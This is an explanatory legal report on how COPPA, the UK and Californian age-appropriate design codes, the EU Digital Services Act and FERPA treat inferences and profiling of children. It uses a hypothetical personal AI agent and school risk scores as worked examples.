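In the largest recent case about a voice assistant, Amazon agreed in May 2023 to pay $25 million over allegations that it kept children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely by default, and that it kept written transcripts even after parents had asked for deletion. The FTC said the recordings were valuable for training Alexa because children speak differently from adults. Amazon denied breaking the law. The settlement required it to delete inactive child profiles and barred it from improving its products with data that customers had asked it to delete. The Rule now exempts a voice recording from the consent requirement if the service uses it only to answer a child's request and then deletes it immediately.

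More recent cases have mostly concerned games and video. Cognosphere, the maker of the game Genshin Impact, agreed in January 2025 to pay $20 million. It allegedly took no corrective action even after it knew that specific users were children, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2025* (2025) reports that Cognosphere also had to block players under 16 from making purchases without a parent's consent. That requirement goes beyond COPPA's age limit and came with separate claims that the company had misled players about costs and the odds of winning prizes. In September 2025 Disney agreed to pay $10 million for allowing data to be collected from children who watched its child-directed videos on YouTube. The same month, Apitor Technology settled allegations that it had let another company's code in its app collect children's data without consent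 (Davis Polk, 2026).

The closest the FTC came to an action over an AI product in this period was a complaint about Snapchat's AI chatbot, which was not a COPPA case. In January 2025 the agency announced that it had referred the complaint to the Justice Department, alleging risks and harm to young users. Loeb & Loeb report that Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and later the FTC's chair, opposed the complaint as a misuse of the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry, which carried no penalty, and ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they limit the risks of companion chatbots to children. The orders included questions about COPPA. Loeb & Loeb's later review, *Children's Online Privacy in 2026* (2026), calls the agency's recent enforcement "somewhat routine".

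In the COPPA cases, the government objected to how companies had collected, kept or shared data. It did not penalise any of them for a prediction about a child, so the dispute over inferred data didn't reach a court in these cases.

### COPPA 2.0 and the KIDS Act

The Senate unanimously passed COPPA 2.0, its bill to extend COPPA to teenagers, on 5 March 2026. The House put its own version into a larger package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, and passed the package on 29 June by 267 votes to 117. Both versions would also widen the knowledge test.

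| | COPPA now | Senate's COPPA 2.0 | House's KIDS Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages that need a parent's consent | Under 13 | Under 13 | Under 14 |
| Ages with teenage protections | None | 13 to 16 | 14 to 17 |
| Knowledge of a user's age | Actual knowledge, unless the service targets children | Actual knowledge, or knowledge fairly implied by the circumstances | Knew or should have known |

According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), the House version would let teenagers find out what information a company has collected from them, challenge its accuracy and have it deleted. It would ban the use of personal information or profiling to aim advertising at a specific child or teenager, but would allow advertisements that match the page or a search. Companies could generally keep a minor's data only as long as they needed it for the service the minor requested. States could keep laws that protect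 minors more strongly.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *June 2026 Redline Comparison of the Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection* (2026) found that the House text is closer to the Senate's than earlier drafts were on consent, knowledge and the duties of schools, and suggested that this might improve its chances of passing. Neither that comparison nor Pillsbury's summary lists inferred data among the changes. If the final law keeps the present definition, a teenager could correct a birthday he had typed in but would have no clear right to correct a company's guess about his health.

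The larger dispute is about the rest of the package. The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act would impose a duty of care, requiring platforms to prevent and reduce certain harms to minors, while the House version expressly disclaims one. On the day of the House vote, Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) described the competing Senate measure as an obstacle. A Senate committee unanimously approved that measure on 5 August (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*), which sent it to the Senate floor with the differences unresolved. It was one of four proposals the committee advanced that day, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, and several senators had called the House package "toothless". As of August, each chamber had passed a version of COPPA 2.0, but they had not agreed on a common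 text.

### One consent for an agent that chooses its own recipients

The boy with the personal agent is 15, so COPPA doesn't protect him. It doesn't require the agent's maker to notify his parents, and it gives neither him nor them a right to have the agent's memory deleted. Both versions of COPPA 2.0 would cover him as a teenager.

Suppose instead that he is 12 and the maker knows it. The maker must get a parent's consent before the agent reads anything. Confirmation by email or text message isn't enough, because the agent will pass his information to other people.

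The maker might argue that much of what the agent reads comes from an email provider and a payment company rather than from the boy. The FTC gave this argument some support when it wrote that age information from a reliable third-party platform isn't collected from a child. But the boy connected these accounts himself, and the Rule defines collection as gathering information from a child "by any means", including passive tracking. The argument is stronger for a message from his coach than for the boy's replies.

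When the agent writes to the friend and the coach and buys the sleep-app subscription, it also gives each recipient information about the boy, and COPPA regulates those disclosures.

A disclosure needs separate consent unless it is integral to the service he asked for. If he had told the agent to write to the coach, that disclosure would clearly be integral. But he asked it only to "manage his week", which arguably includes replying to invitations but hardly includes giving his name and email address to a sleep company. A vaguer instruction makes it easier for the maker to call every disclosure integral and leaves the parent knowing less about what she agreed to.

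Whether or not separate consent is required, the maker has to describe all these disclosures in its notices. The direct notice can use categories, such as "people in your child's contacts". The online notice has to give the identities of third parties as well as their categories, but a company can't name in advance a coach its agent will write to two months later. An ordinary email service for children has the same problem, since it can't list everyone its users will write to. A regulator may well accept categories there, because the child picks each recipient. But the agent picks recipients itself, so the parent learns much less from a category about where the information will go.

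The FTC left room for a partial solution. An operator may wait to ask for consent to a disclosure until the child first tries to use the feature that involves it, as long as it then tells the parent what it will disclose, to whom and why. An agent could similarly ask the parent to approve a list of contacts and a few kinds of message at the start, then stop and ask before writing to anyone else or buying anything. If it asked too often, however, the parent would probably start approving requests without reading them, a problem companies raised when they opposed separate consent.

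Under the FTC's standard, a parent's consent to third-party disclosures must be informed and specific. A single consent can probably meet that standard for a narrow agent that keeps a calendar and writes to approved contacts, but probably not for an agent with standing permission to deal with anyone it chooses, for reasons it works out along the way. In that case, the parent would be agreeing to disclosures that even the agent's maker couldn't describe.

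Consent also would not settle what happens to the conclusion that the boy is sleeping badly and in a low mood. His parents could ask to review what the maker had collected from him, which might include private messages from his friends. But they might not see the inference about his mood, because the maker could argue that it had not collected that inference from him.

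## Profiling switched off by default: age-appropriate design codes

A parent who receives a COPPA notice must judge a company's plans for her child's data and accept or refuse them. Age-appropriate design codes shift more of that work to the company, which must make the more private settings the default. For predictions about children, the main rule is that profiling is off by default. The UK and California both adopted such a rule, but a federal appeals court ruled in March 2026 that California's wording was probably too vague to enforce.

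### Legal force and scope of the UK code

The Data Protection Act 2018 required the ICO to write the code, usually known as the Children's Code. Its 15 standards "do not ban or specifically prescribe", according to the ICO's *Age appropriate design*. A company doesn't break the law merely by departing from one of them. But the ICO and the courts must take the code into account where it is relevant, and a company that ignored it would struggle to show that it had used children's data fairly, as the UK GDPR requires. The ICO can fine companies that breach the UK GDPR up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

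The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 moved part of this into legislation. It requires companies designing online services that children are likely to use to consider how best to protect and support them, and to allow for children's different needs at different ages. In its *Children's Code Strategy progress update* (2025), the ICO said it would consider what the Act means for the code.

The code covers apps, games, social networks, search engines, streaming services and connected toys, among others. It covers the homework website in the school case only if the company uses pupils' answers for its own purposes as well as the school's. The girl's protection therefore depends partly on the school's contract with the company, which she has never seen. The government plans regulations that will require the ICO to write a separate code on educational technology, which may settle whether such websites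 are covered.

A company covered by the code must carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks to users and how to reduce them. A video app, for instance, would describe the data behind its recommendations and explain why it needs each item. It would ask children and parents for their views where possible. It would also list possible harms, such as lost sleep or violent videos, estimate how likely and serious each one is, and record what it plans to do about them. If a high risk remains, the company must consult the ICO before it goes ahead.

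### How standard 12 works

Standard 12 covers profiling. Suppose the video app has a 13-year-old user. The company would first separate its purposes for profiling her. It may predict which videos she will watch, which advertisements she will tap, whom she might know and how old she is. The ICO's *Profiling* rejects "providing a personalised service" as too general a purpose, and it rejects a single switch for several kinds of profiling.

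The company then works out which kinds of profiling the service can't do without. Profiling that is essential to the core service the child has asked for doesn't need a switch, because turning it off would leave her nothing to use. The ICO applies this exception only where profiling is "completely intrinsic to the service". Personalised advertising almost never qualifies, even if it pays for everything else, because she opened the app to watch videos. The recommendation feed is harder to classify. On a strict reading it needs a switch, because the app could sort videos by date or topic or let her search for them, but many users would say the feed is the core service.

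All other profiling must be off by default unless the company can demonstrate a compelling reason to have it on, taking account of the child's best interests. In one of the ICO's examples, a service might detect that a disabled child needs subtitles and keep them on. In another, a publisher that follows a press code and has editorial control might be able to justify personalising a news feed. Profiling for a company's commercial benefit normally stays off.

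If the girl turns a setting on, the app must tell her at that point, in language suited to her age, what will happen to her data and what the risks are. It should also encourage her to ask an adult for help, and to leave the setting off if she is unsure.

Once profiling is on, the company must keep it from harming the child, for example by testing its algorithms, labelling videos and using human moderators. The ICO holds the company responsible for what it recommends based on the child's data, even if another user made the video. The ICO's list of harmful material includes both posts that promote anorexia and techniques for prolonging use, such as notifications sent in response to inactivity. A company that can't put suitable safeguards in place must not profile children to recommend content and must prevent them from turning the setting on.

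Companies may not need to let children switch off profiling used to prevent sexual exploitation, meet a legal duty or establish users' ages. Age prediction like ChatGPT's could therefore run on every user, but the company shouldn't reuse the data it collects for that purpose to choose advertisements.

### What enforcement has achieved

The ICO began a campaign in April 2024 to make social media and video platforms follow the code, and assessed 32 of them. Most of the resulting changes came through negotiation. According to the ICO's progress update, X stopped showing advertisements to children and Viber turned off personalised advertising for under-18s. Other platforms made children's profiles private by default or removed location data from them.

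Some companies responded by excluding children. Flickr and BeFriend changed their terms to admit only adults, and Frog left the UK. These changes reduce how much children's data the companies are supposed to collect, but they also take services away from teenagers who may have used them safely. Changing the terms also doesn't by itself stop children from using a service.

The ICO said improvements had affected more than three million child users by October 2025. MLex's *Platforms' privacy upgrades have reached millions of children, UK watchdog says* (2026) put the figure at close to five million in August 2026. These figures measure how many children the changes reached but not how much they helped, since a child whose profile no longer shows her location counts the same as one who no longer sees personalised advertisements.

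The fines have mostly concerned age checks. In February 2026 the ICO fined Reddit £14.47 million and MediaLab, the owner of the image-sharing site Imgur, £247,590. Reddit abandoned its appeal in December, according to Wraight (2026), *ICO's £14.47m fine on Reddit becomes final as appeal is withdrawn*. Reddit's terms barred children under 13, but the ICO found that the company could not reliably enforce this and so had no lawful basis for using those children's data. Reddit also allowed teenagers on the site, yet it had not assessed the risks to children before January 2025. The ICO's general counsel said that platforms can't leave their sites open to children and then claim that children weren't meant to use them.

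Neither fine was for switching on profiling by default. The ICO investigation closest to standard 12, announced in March 2025, concerns how TikTok uses the data of 13- to 17-year-olds to recommend videos. TikTok told the BBC that its recommender systems operate under "strict and comprehensive measures" (*TikTok investigated over use of children's data*).

The investigation soon stalled when TikTok appealed against the ICO's information notice, a legal demand for documents and answers. TikTok argued that the notice concerned data it processed for journalistic, academic, artistic or literary purposes, which have special protection in UK law. It didn't have to hand over anything while the appeal was pending. In its *Response to the government consultation*, the ICO has since asked the government to end full appeals on the merits against such notices.

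TikTok made the same argument against a £12.7 million fine that the ICO imposed in 2023 for using the data of children under 13. MLex's *TikTok loses preliminary appeal over £12.7m UK child-privacy fine* (2026) reported that the Upper Tribunal rejected the argument in August. The judges ruled that it wasn't enough for TikTok's processing merely to help distribute journalistic or artistic material. This reasoning also weakens TikTok's case against the information notice, because a recommender system does much the same thing. TikTok agreed to pay the fine in September, according to The News International's *TikTok drops appeal, agrees to pay £12.7m child data fine* (2026). That article doesn't distinguish clearly between the two appeals, so it is unclear whether TikTok also gave up its challenge to the notice.

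The ICO's *Open letter issued to tech firms to strengthen age checks* (2026) says that the regulator also asked Meta in December 2025 how Instagram's recommender systems use children's data. In August 2026 the ICO extended its campaign by six months, and it was still considering action over age checks at six high-risk services.

The children's rights charity 5Rights welcomed the 2025 investigations but had complained the year before about repeated breaches of children's data protection. In *TikTok, Reddit and Imgur investigated for UK Age Appropriate Design Code breach*, it said it had asked for robust enforcement and more openness about the ICO's work. The complaint was partly justified, because although negotiation has changed many default settings, none of these cases has tested how far a company can treat a personalised feed as its core service.

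### Ireland and the Digital Services Act

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest technology companies under the GDPR because their European headquarters are in Dublin. In 2021 it published the Fundamentals for a Child-Oriented Approach to Data Processing, a set of 14 principles that are guidance on the GDPR and have no separate legal force. Their approach to profiling is narrower than the UK code's in one respect, because they focus on marketing and advertising. Companies should not profile children for those purposes unless they can clearly show that it is in the child's best interests, which would be difficult for most advertising. The Fundamentals also discourage companies from shutting children out to avoid their duties, as some did in the UK.

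Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act is stricter. It forbids online platforms from showing a user advertisements based on profiling with her personal data if they are aware "with reasonable certainty" that she is a minor. The ban applies even if she or her parents consent, or the platform claims a compelling reason. But it covers only advertisements, and platforms don't have to collect more data to find out who is a minor.

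Article 28 also requires platforms accessible to minors to provide a high level of privacy, safety and security, but how they must do so is more open to argument. In July 2026 the EU found that TikTok hadn't done enough to keep minors safe, which could bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of its annual revenue (Chen, *EU says TikTok hasn't done enough to ensure minors' safety*, 2026). In November the EU made a further accusation about TikTok's For You page, a recommendation feed it wants the company to change to protect users' mental health (Holt, *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*, 2026). The UK's investigation, by contrast, was held up over access to documents.

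Article 28 applies to online platforms, meaning services that store information for users and distribute it to the public. A personal agent that reads a boy's email and writes to his coach doesn't distribute anything to the public, so it probably isn't covered.

### California's two-part test

California's legislature passed its Age-Appropriate Design Code Act unanimously. The state attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one.

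The Act bans a business from profiling a child by default unless it can show that it has appropriate safeguards to protect children and that the profiling meets one of two conditions. Either the profiling is necessary to provide the service the child requested, and is limited to the parts with which the child is "actively and knowingly engaged", or the business has a "compelling reason that profiling is in the best interests of children".

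A music app might predict which song a 14-year-old wants to hear next. If she has asked for a personalised station, the prediction is arguably necessary and she knows the app is making it. If the app also infers from her listening that she has recently gone through a break-up, and uses this to recommend a dating quiz, she isn't knowingly engaged with that feature, so the company would need to argue that the inference is in children's best interests. It would need safeguards in either case.

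NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued before the Act took effect. In September 2023, a federal judge blocked the whole Act with a preliminary injunction, an order that stops a state from enforcing a law while a case continues. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, lifted most of that order. It kept the block on the Act's impact assessments because requiring companies to give opinions about harmful content probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The judge then blocked the whole Act again, and California appealed.

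### The ruling of 12 March 2026

NetChoice had brought a facial challenge, which attacks a law as a whole rather than its application to one company. To win on free speech grounds, it had to identify the law's full range of applications and show that the unconstitutional ones substantially outweighed the rest. The Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026) held that NetChoice hadn't done this for the definition of who must comply. California had pointed out that children may use ride-hailing, ticketing and payment apps, where applying the Act has little to do with speech, and NetChoice didn't directly answer those examples.

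The duty to estimate ages survived for similar reasons. The lower court had assumed that estimating ages would mean collecting more sensitive data and deciding which content suited which age. The appeals court noted that the provision doesn't mention restricting content, that a business can avoid estimating ages by giving every user a child's privacy protections, and that California had offered evidence of methods needing no extra data. It sent the question back to the lower court because the parties had not fully developed the facts. One of NetChoice's arguments may still work. How certain a company must be of a user's age depends on the risks of its "data management practices". If that phrase includes the risk of harmful content, as it did in the impact assessment rule, the duty could raise free speech problems.

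The limits on data use, including the profiling rule, failed because the court found them too vague. A law must define what it forbids clearly enough for people to obey it, and judges apply this requirement more strictly when speech is involved.

California argued that "best interests" was a familiar legal term, which its courts used to decide custody, guardianship and juvenile cases. The court agreed that the standard was clear in those cases, but said this was because a judge studies one child's circumstances. A company that runs a music app has to decide in advance whether a feature is in the best interests of every child who might use it. The court held that, without the facts of a particular child's life, the phrase did not give companies enough notice of what the Act prohibited.

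Another provision banned uses of data that a company knew, or had reason to know, were "materially detrimental" to a child's health or well-being. California said the phrase had a plain meaning, and gave the examples of connecting a child with an abuser or recommending tobacco. The court replied that these were extreme cases, and that the difficult ones were lost sleep, distraction and hurt feelings. It also rejected the argument that the knowledge requirement made the rule clear enough, because a company can't know that it is causing material detriment if the term is undefined. Because the provision refers to "a child", a company with millions of young users could be liable if its use of data was materially detrimental to any one of them.

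The ruling left the Act in pieces, as Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* set out.

| Part of the Act | Position after the ruling |
|---|---|
| Estimating ages, or protecting all users as children | California may enforce it |
| High-privacy default settings | California may enforce it |
| Privacy information that children can understand | California may enforce it |
| A visible signal when someone is tracking a child | California may enforce it |
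| Limits on data use, including profiling by default | Blocked as too vague |
| Ban on manipulative design ("dark patterns") that harms children or weakens their privacy | Blocked as too vague |
| Impact assessments | Blocked on free speech grounds since the first injunction |
| A 90-day period for companies to correct violations | Blocked along with the impact assessments |

The case returned to the district court, which must reconsider age estimation and decide whether the legislature would have passed the Act without the 90-day period. These are preliminary rulings about who is likely to win, so a later ruling could in principle revive the profiling rule.

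The duty to set high-privacy defaults may not fully replace the blocked profiling rule, because it applies only to the privacy settings a business provides. A company that profiles children and offers no setting to turn profiling off may have no default to set. The duty also has an exception for a compelling reason in "the best interests of children", a phrase the court found too vague elsewhere in the Act.

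### Whether "best interests" can work as a rule for companies

The UK code relies on the same standard, and British companies have had to work with it for years. Part of the difference is legal. In the UK, a company's liability comes from the UK GDPR, and the code explains how to apply it. In California, the phrase itself determined whether a company had broken the law and faced a penalty for each affected child. British courts also don't strike down statutes for vagueness the way American courts do.

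California relied on family law, where a judge decides about one child at a time, while the ICO relies on the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. The Convention makes children's best interests a primary consideration in all actions concerning them, including laws and policies that affect many children at once. The UN committee that interprets the Convention has said the standard applies to children as a group as well as individually. On that view, it is normal to ask whether a practice is good for a class of users. The United States has signed the Convention but never ratified it, so California had less reason to rely on it in court.

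But the Convention doesn't resolve the court's practical objection. The ICO's *Profiling for content delivery and service personalisation* applies the Convention's rights to profiling one by one. For example, it says that a service puts the right to protection from drug abuse at risk by targeting alcohol at children, and supports that right by targeting them with protective information. Those cases are easy, but many features help some children and harm others. A feed that finds other gay teenagers for an isolated boy may keep his classmate awake until two in the morning, and neither the Convention nor the guidance says how to weigh the benefit against the harm.

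Broad standards are common in American law, and manufacturers must apply one, the ban on unreasonably dangerous products, to millions of customers they will never meet. That rule differs from the profiling test because courts have spent decades working out what it means, and because selling a physical product isn't speech. The stronger criticism of the ruling is that it blocked too much. The first route through the profiling test depends on whether the profiling is necessary for a service the child requested, and doesn't mention best interests. The court blocked the whole test without analysing that route separately. A legislature that wanted a profiling rule to survive could keep the first route and drop the second, although companies would then lose an exception that sometimes helps children.

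### Maryland, Vermont and Nebraska

Maryland's 2024 code has a profiling test very close to California's, but it defines the best interests of children. Under that definition, a company must not use children's data or design a product in a way that benefits the company at children's expense and leads to foreseeable and material physical or financial harm, severe and foreseeable psychological harm, a highly offensive intrusion on privacy, or discrimination. The definition addresses part of the Ninth Circuit's objection, since hurt feelings would rarely count as severe psychological harm. It is less clear how a company would tell ordinary lost sleep from severe harm. NetChoice challenged the Maryland law in February 2025.

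Vermont's 2025 law omits the phrase. It gives companies a minimum duty of care not to use minors' data, or design their services, in ways that cause foreseeable emotional distress, compulsive use or discrimination. It also bars them from using a minor's data to choose or rank media for her unless the data consists of her explicit requests, her settings or a search she has just made. A company could show her more cat videos if she asked for them, but not because she had watched one for a long time. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

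Nebraska's law, also from 2025, has no general best-interests test either. It limits companies to the minimum data they need for the parts of a service a user has knowingly chosen, and allows profiling only where the requested service needs it. This is close to using only the first route in California's test. Rules like Vermont's and Nebraska's are easier to follow because they depend on what the user did, which a company can check in its own records, rather than on what is good for the user.

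### A personal agent with profiling switched off

Suppose the boy with the personal agent lives in the UK. The agent's terms of service allow only adults, but the Reddit case shows that such terms offer a company little protection if it doesn't enforce them. If under-18s are likely to use the agent, the code applies, and the maker has to decide which parts of the agent's work count as profiling and which of those the boy asked for.

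An agent profiles a child when it uses his history to predict how he will behave or feel. Spotting two appointments at the same time and proposing to move one isn't profiling, because the agent is comparing calendar entries without evaluating anything about him.

| What the agent does | Is it profiling? | Is it part of the core service? | Likely default under the UK code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds two clashing appointments | Probably not | Yes | No profiling switch needed |
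| Follows his written rule, "no practice before nine" | Probably not | Yes | No profiling switch needed |
| Learns that he usually cancels early practices and suggests later ones | Yes | Arguable | Off, if it can plan his week without this |
| Infers that he is sleeping badly and in a low mood | Yes, and close to health data | No | Off |
| Buys a sleep app because of that inference | Yes | No | Off |

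The maker's best argument, on the third row, is that people choose a personal agent over a calendar because it learns their habits, so an agent without memory would be a different and worse product. But the ICO's test is whether a usable service would remain. An agent that reads the boy's calendar, drafts replies to his messages and follows his written instructions can still manage his week. On the ICO's narrow reading, the maker could keep memory for what the boy tells the agent and put memory for what it infers about him behind a switch. "Manage his week" also looks much like "providing a personalised service", which the ICO considers too general a purpose, so the maker would need separate switches for scheduling habits, shopping and health.

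The answer would be more definite under California's blocked test. The boy is actively and knowingly engaged with his calendar, but not with an estimate of his mood that he doesn't know exists. The maker would have to justify that estimate as being in the best interests of children, and the court found that part of the test too vague. Vermont's rule on recommendations would protect him less, because it covers the choice of media and his agent mostly writes messages and makes bookings.

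The maker might claim a compelling reason for inferring mood, since an agent that notices signs of self-harm could get him help. The UK code allows profiling for child protection without a setting to turn it on or off. That would support a narrow, separate safety check, but not cancelling his football or buying an app. The maker would need to keep the result of the check away from the parts of the agent that do those things.

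Switching profiling off is also technically harder in an agent than in a video app. A company can replace a personalised feed with a list sorted by date, but the agent's language model has to read the boy's messages to answer them, and it may infer from them that he is unhappy. A switch can stop the software from saving that inference to memory, but it can't reliably stop the inference from influencing the next reply. Standard 12 doesn't expressly require the agent to get his approval before it spends money or turns down an invitation, though that could be one of the measures the maker must take to prevent harm.

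Defaults may protect a child using an AI agent less than they protect a child using a feed. The ICO's *Default settings* relies on the fact that many children never change their settings. But a boy who has connected his email and payment account to an agent wants it to work well, so he will probably agree when it offers to remember more. The code bars companies from nudging children to weaken their privacy settings, so the agent's maker could explain the option but not press him to accept it.

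His friends don't get even that choice, because only the account holder controls the switches and they have no account. The agent reads what they write to him and may infer things about them too. For instance, it may infer that the boy whose Friday invitation it declined has fallen out with his parents. No default setting protects this friend's data, although the UK GDPR still does.

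## Control over school records: FERPA and state student privacy laws

COPPA and the design codes mainly regulate companies, while FERPA regulates schools. Congress passed FERPA in 1974, when most school records were on paper. The law's sponsor, Senator James Buckley, objected to secret files that parents couldn't check, and Congress also wanted to stop schools from sharing children's information with outsiders. FERPA therefore controls who can see a record, but not what a school may predict or decide from it.

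FERPA applies only to schools that receive funding from the Department of Education, so it covers nearly all public schools but leaves out many private ones. Clarke (2026), in *Logged In, Left Behind*, describes Alpha School, a private school where software teaches mathematics and reading while recording every click and pause. If a school like that takes no money from the Department, FERPA doesn't protect its pupils.

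### What parents can see, correct and refuse

A school has up to 45 days to respond when parents ask to see their child's records, but it doesn't have to volunteer what the records contain. In *Statement of Cody Venzke*, his 2025 testimony to Congress for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Venzke noted that the Department had confirmed this earlier that year. The right to inspect therefore does little for parents who have never heard of the school's risk scores. Venzke also said parents get "the runaround" when they try to review records kept by education software companies.

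Parents also have the right to ask a school to amend a record that is inaccurate, misleading or a violation of the child's privacy, according to the U.S. Department of Education. If the school refuses, they can have a hearing. If it still refuses, they can add a statement to the record, and the school must include the statement whenever it discloses the disputed part.

A FERPA hearing can correct a factual error but can't replace the school's judgement. The law's sponsors explained in 1974 that a parent could challenge a grade the school had recorded wrongly, but could not argue that the teacher should have given a higher one. A federal appeals court applied the same limit to a university student in Tarka v. Cunningham (1990). Without this limit, any disputed mark could lead to a hearing. In the school case, the 12-year-old's parents could have the attendance register corrected if it recorded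 her orthodontist's appointments as truancy, but they couldn't use FERPA to make the school move her back to her old group.

A school needs a parent's written consent before disclosing student records, with 16 exceptions. For example, it may disclose records in response to a lawful subpoena. This exception matters more now that immigration authorities have asked for student records, as the ACLU (2025) describes in its guidance for schools. A school may also share records in an emergency if it finds an "articulable and significant threat" to someone's health or safety.

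FERPA's research exception lets a school give records to an organisation that develops, validates or administers "predictive tests" for it. The two must sign an agreement that limits the use of the data, and the organisation must destroy identifiable data it no longer needs for the study. Congress thus treated prediction as a reason to share records and did not limit the prediction itself. Some early-warning systems have raised many false alarms, but a school that runs one on its own computers doesn't need an exception, because it discloses no records to anyone outside.

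### What it means to maintain a record

Whether a document counts as an education record often depends on whether the school "maintains" it. The Supreme Court considered that word in Owasso Independent School District v. Falvo (2002), after an Oklahoma mother objected to teachers letting pupils mark one another's papers and call out the scores. The Court held that the scores weren't education records, at least until a teacher entered them in a gradebook. It explained that "maintain" suggests keeping a record in a filing cabinet in a records room or "on a permanent secure database", whereas a pupil who marks a classmate's quiz has it for only a few minutes.

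Courts and the Department of Education have differed on when digital files count as education records. In S.A. v. Tulare County Office of Education (2009), a federal court in California held that emails about a pupil were education records only if the school had placed them in his file. Venzke, citing Department documents, counts emails about students as education records without that condition.

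The Department has also taken the view that parents' right of access isn't limited to a pupil's official file. In January 2026 it found that California's education department had violated FERPA with guidance that treated support plans for transgender pupils as separate from the file parents can see. *Justice Department says schools must share gender identity records with parents* (Lumpkin, 2026) reported that a Justice Department opinion of 2 December took a similar view. The opinion isn't binding, and California has sued over the January finding. The same reasoning would mean that a school couldn't withhold a pupil's risk score just because its software stores scores in a separate database.

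A teacher's private notes are exempt from FERPA as long as she keeps them in her sole possession and shows them to no one except a substitute. They lose the exemption once she shares them with other staff.

### Software companies as school officials

A school may share records without a parent's consent with "school officials" who need them for their work. These include teachers and, under the Department's guidance, can also include software companies. Cole's guide to FERPA, updated in June 2026, sets out the conditions.

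The company must perform an institutional service or function that the school would otherwise assign to employees. Marking homework qualifies. So does tracking which pupils are falling behind, because counsellors and heads of department already do this. Using pupils' answers to develop an unrelated product doesn't qualify, because the school wouldn't have assigned that work to its staff.

The company must also be under the school's "direct control" in how it uses and maintains the records. A contract can be enough to establish this control, and in some cases so can the company's standard terms of service. The control doesn't extend to the software's conclusions. A homework company can meet the condition by agreeing to keep and delete data as the school instructs, even if nobody at the school knows how the software calculated that the girl had a 70 per cent chance of failing.

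The company may use the records only for the purpose for which the school shared them, and it generally can't pass them on without consent. It usually can't sell them or use them for another product. The school must use reasonable methods to limit each official to records in which they have a "legitimate educational interest". A homework company may need marks and class lists but would rarely need the nurse's notes.

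FERPA requires schools to keep a list of many of the outsiders who obtain a child's records. The list doesn't have to include school officials, a category that can cover software companies, so parents can't rely on it to find out which of these companies have read their child's file.

The limits on reuse don't apply once a company has removed everything that identifies a pupil. Clarke calls this a loophole, because researchers have re-identified people in such data and because a model trained on it still learns from real pupils' behaviour. Clarke goes too far in arguing that FERPA also lets vendors process pupils' data for their own commercial purposes unchecked, since the Department's guidance generally forbids this while the data identifies pupils. Clarke's criticism of enforcement is better supported, as Clarke reports that by 2025 the Department had never imposed a financial penalty on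 a school for violating FERPA.

### Why families cannot sue

The Department of Education can withhold or end a school's federal funding, but it first gives the school time to comply. It also looks for a policy or practice of violations, so one wrongly disclosed file may have no consequences for the school.

Families can complain to the U.S. Department of Education, but they can't sue under FERPA. In Gonzaga University v. Doe (2002), a student who hoped to become a teacher sued after a university employee told the state's teacher certification office about an allegation of sexual misconduct against him. A jury awarded him $450,000 on his FERPA claim. The Supreme Court reversed that award because Congress had written FERPA as a condition on federal funding and had not clearly given individuals a right they could enforce in court.

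Federal pressure can change a school district's policy without a lawsuit. Lumpkin reports that Anne Arundel County Public Schools, a large Maryland district, changed its policy on gender identity records after federal officials accused it of violating FERPA. The U.S. Department of Education had made such policies a "priority concern". The department hasn't given predictive software similar priority, so parents who complain about a risk score can expect less help.

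A bill introduced in Congress, the Parental Rights Relief Act, would let families sue. Cole points out that they would still have to show a concrete injury. The Supreme Court applied that requirement in TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), which concerned credit files that wrongly linked people to a list of suspected terrorists and criminals. Only people whose files TransUnion had sent to businesses, rather than just kept in its database, could sue for damages over the false label. On that reasoning, a pupil who lost a place on a course because of a false prediction would have a much better case than one whose prediction nobody had used.

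### When a school can consent under COPPA

FERPA lets a school share records it already has, but a homework company also collects new information directly from children, so COPPA applies if they are under 13. The FTC has long allowed a school to consent in a parent's place if the company uses the information only for an educational purpose the school has authorised and for no other commercial purpose. Otherwise, a teacher might have to wait for every pupil's parents to reply before setting an online exercise.

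This permission comes from FTC guidance, not the COPPA Rule. In 2024, the FTC proposed adding an exception for schools that would have required a written agreement between the school and the company. The company could have used the data to improve the service the school had authorised, but not for unrelated purposes. The FTC left the exception out of its 2025 amendments because the Department of Education was planning changes to its FERPA regulations that might have conflicted with it.

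Schools and companies therefore still rely on the older guidance. The Rule doesn't settle whether a single teacher can consent or whether the district must, what the agreement has to contain, or how far improving a product counts as education. A school probably can't consent to a company using the girl's answers to train a general-purpose AI model, because a model sold to other customers serves a separate commercial purpose. The company would then have to ask her parents.

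In 2023 the FTC alleged that Edmodo, a classroom platform, had used children's data for advertising and had left schools and teachers to deal with COPPA's requirements. The settlement included a $6 million penalty, which the government suspended because the company couldn't pay. Clarke notes that Edmodo also had to delete models and algorithms trained on data it had collected unlawfully. The FTC used COPPA to penalise a vendor that the Department couldn't have fined under FERPA.

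### State laws against building profiles of pupils

California passed the Student Online Personal Information Protection Act (SOPIPA) in 2014, and Clarke reports that more than 13 states now have student privacy laws that supplement FERPA. Many of these laws follow California's model. SOPIPA binds the software company directly, whatever its contract with the school allows. It covers a service if it is designed and marketed for schools and its operator knows that it is used mainly for school purposes.

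Such a company may not sell pupils' information or use it for targeted advertising. It also may not use information "created or gathered" by its service "to amass a profile" about a pupil, except to further school purposes. The word "created" makes this broader than COPPA's rule on information collected from a child. The homework service created the prediction that the girl will fail, so the company couldn't add it to a profile used to market private tutoring to her parents.

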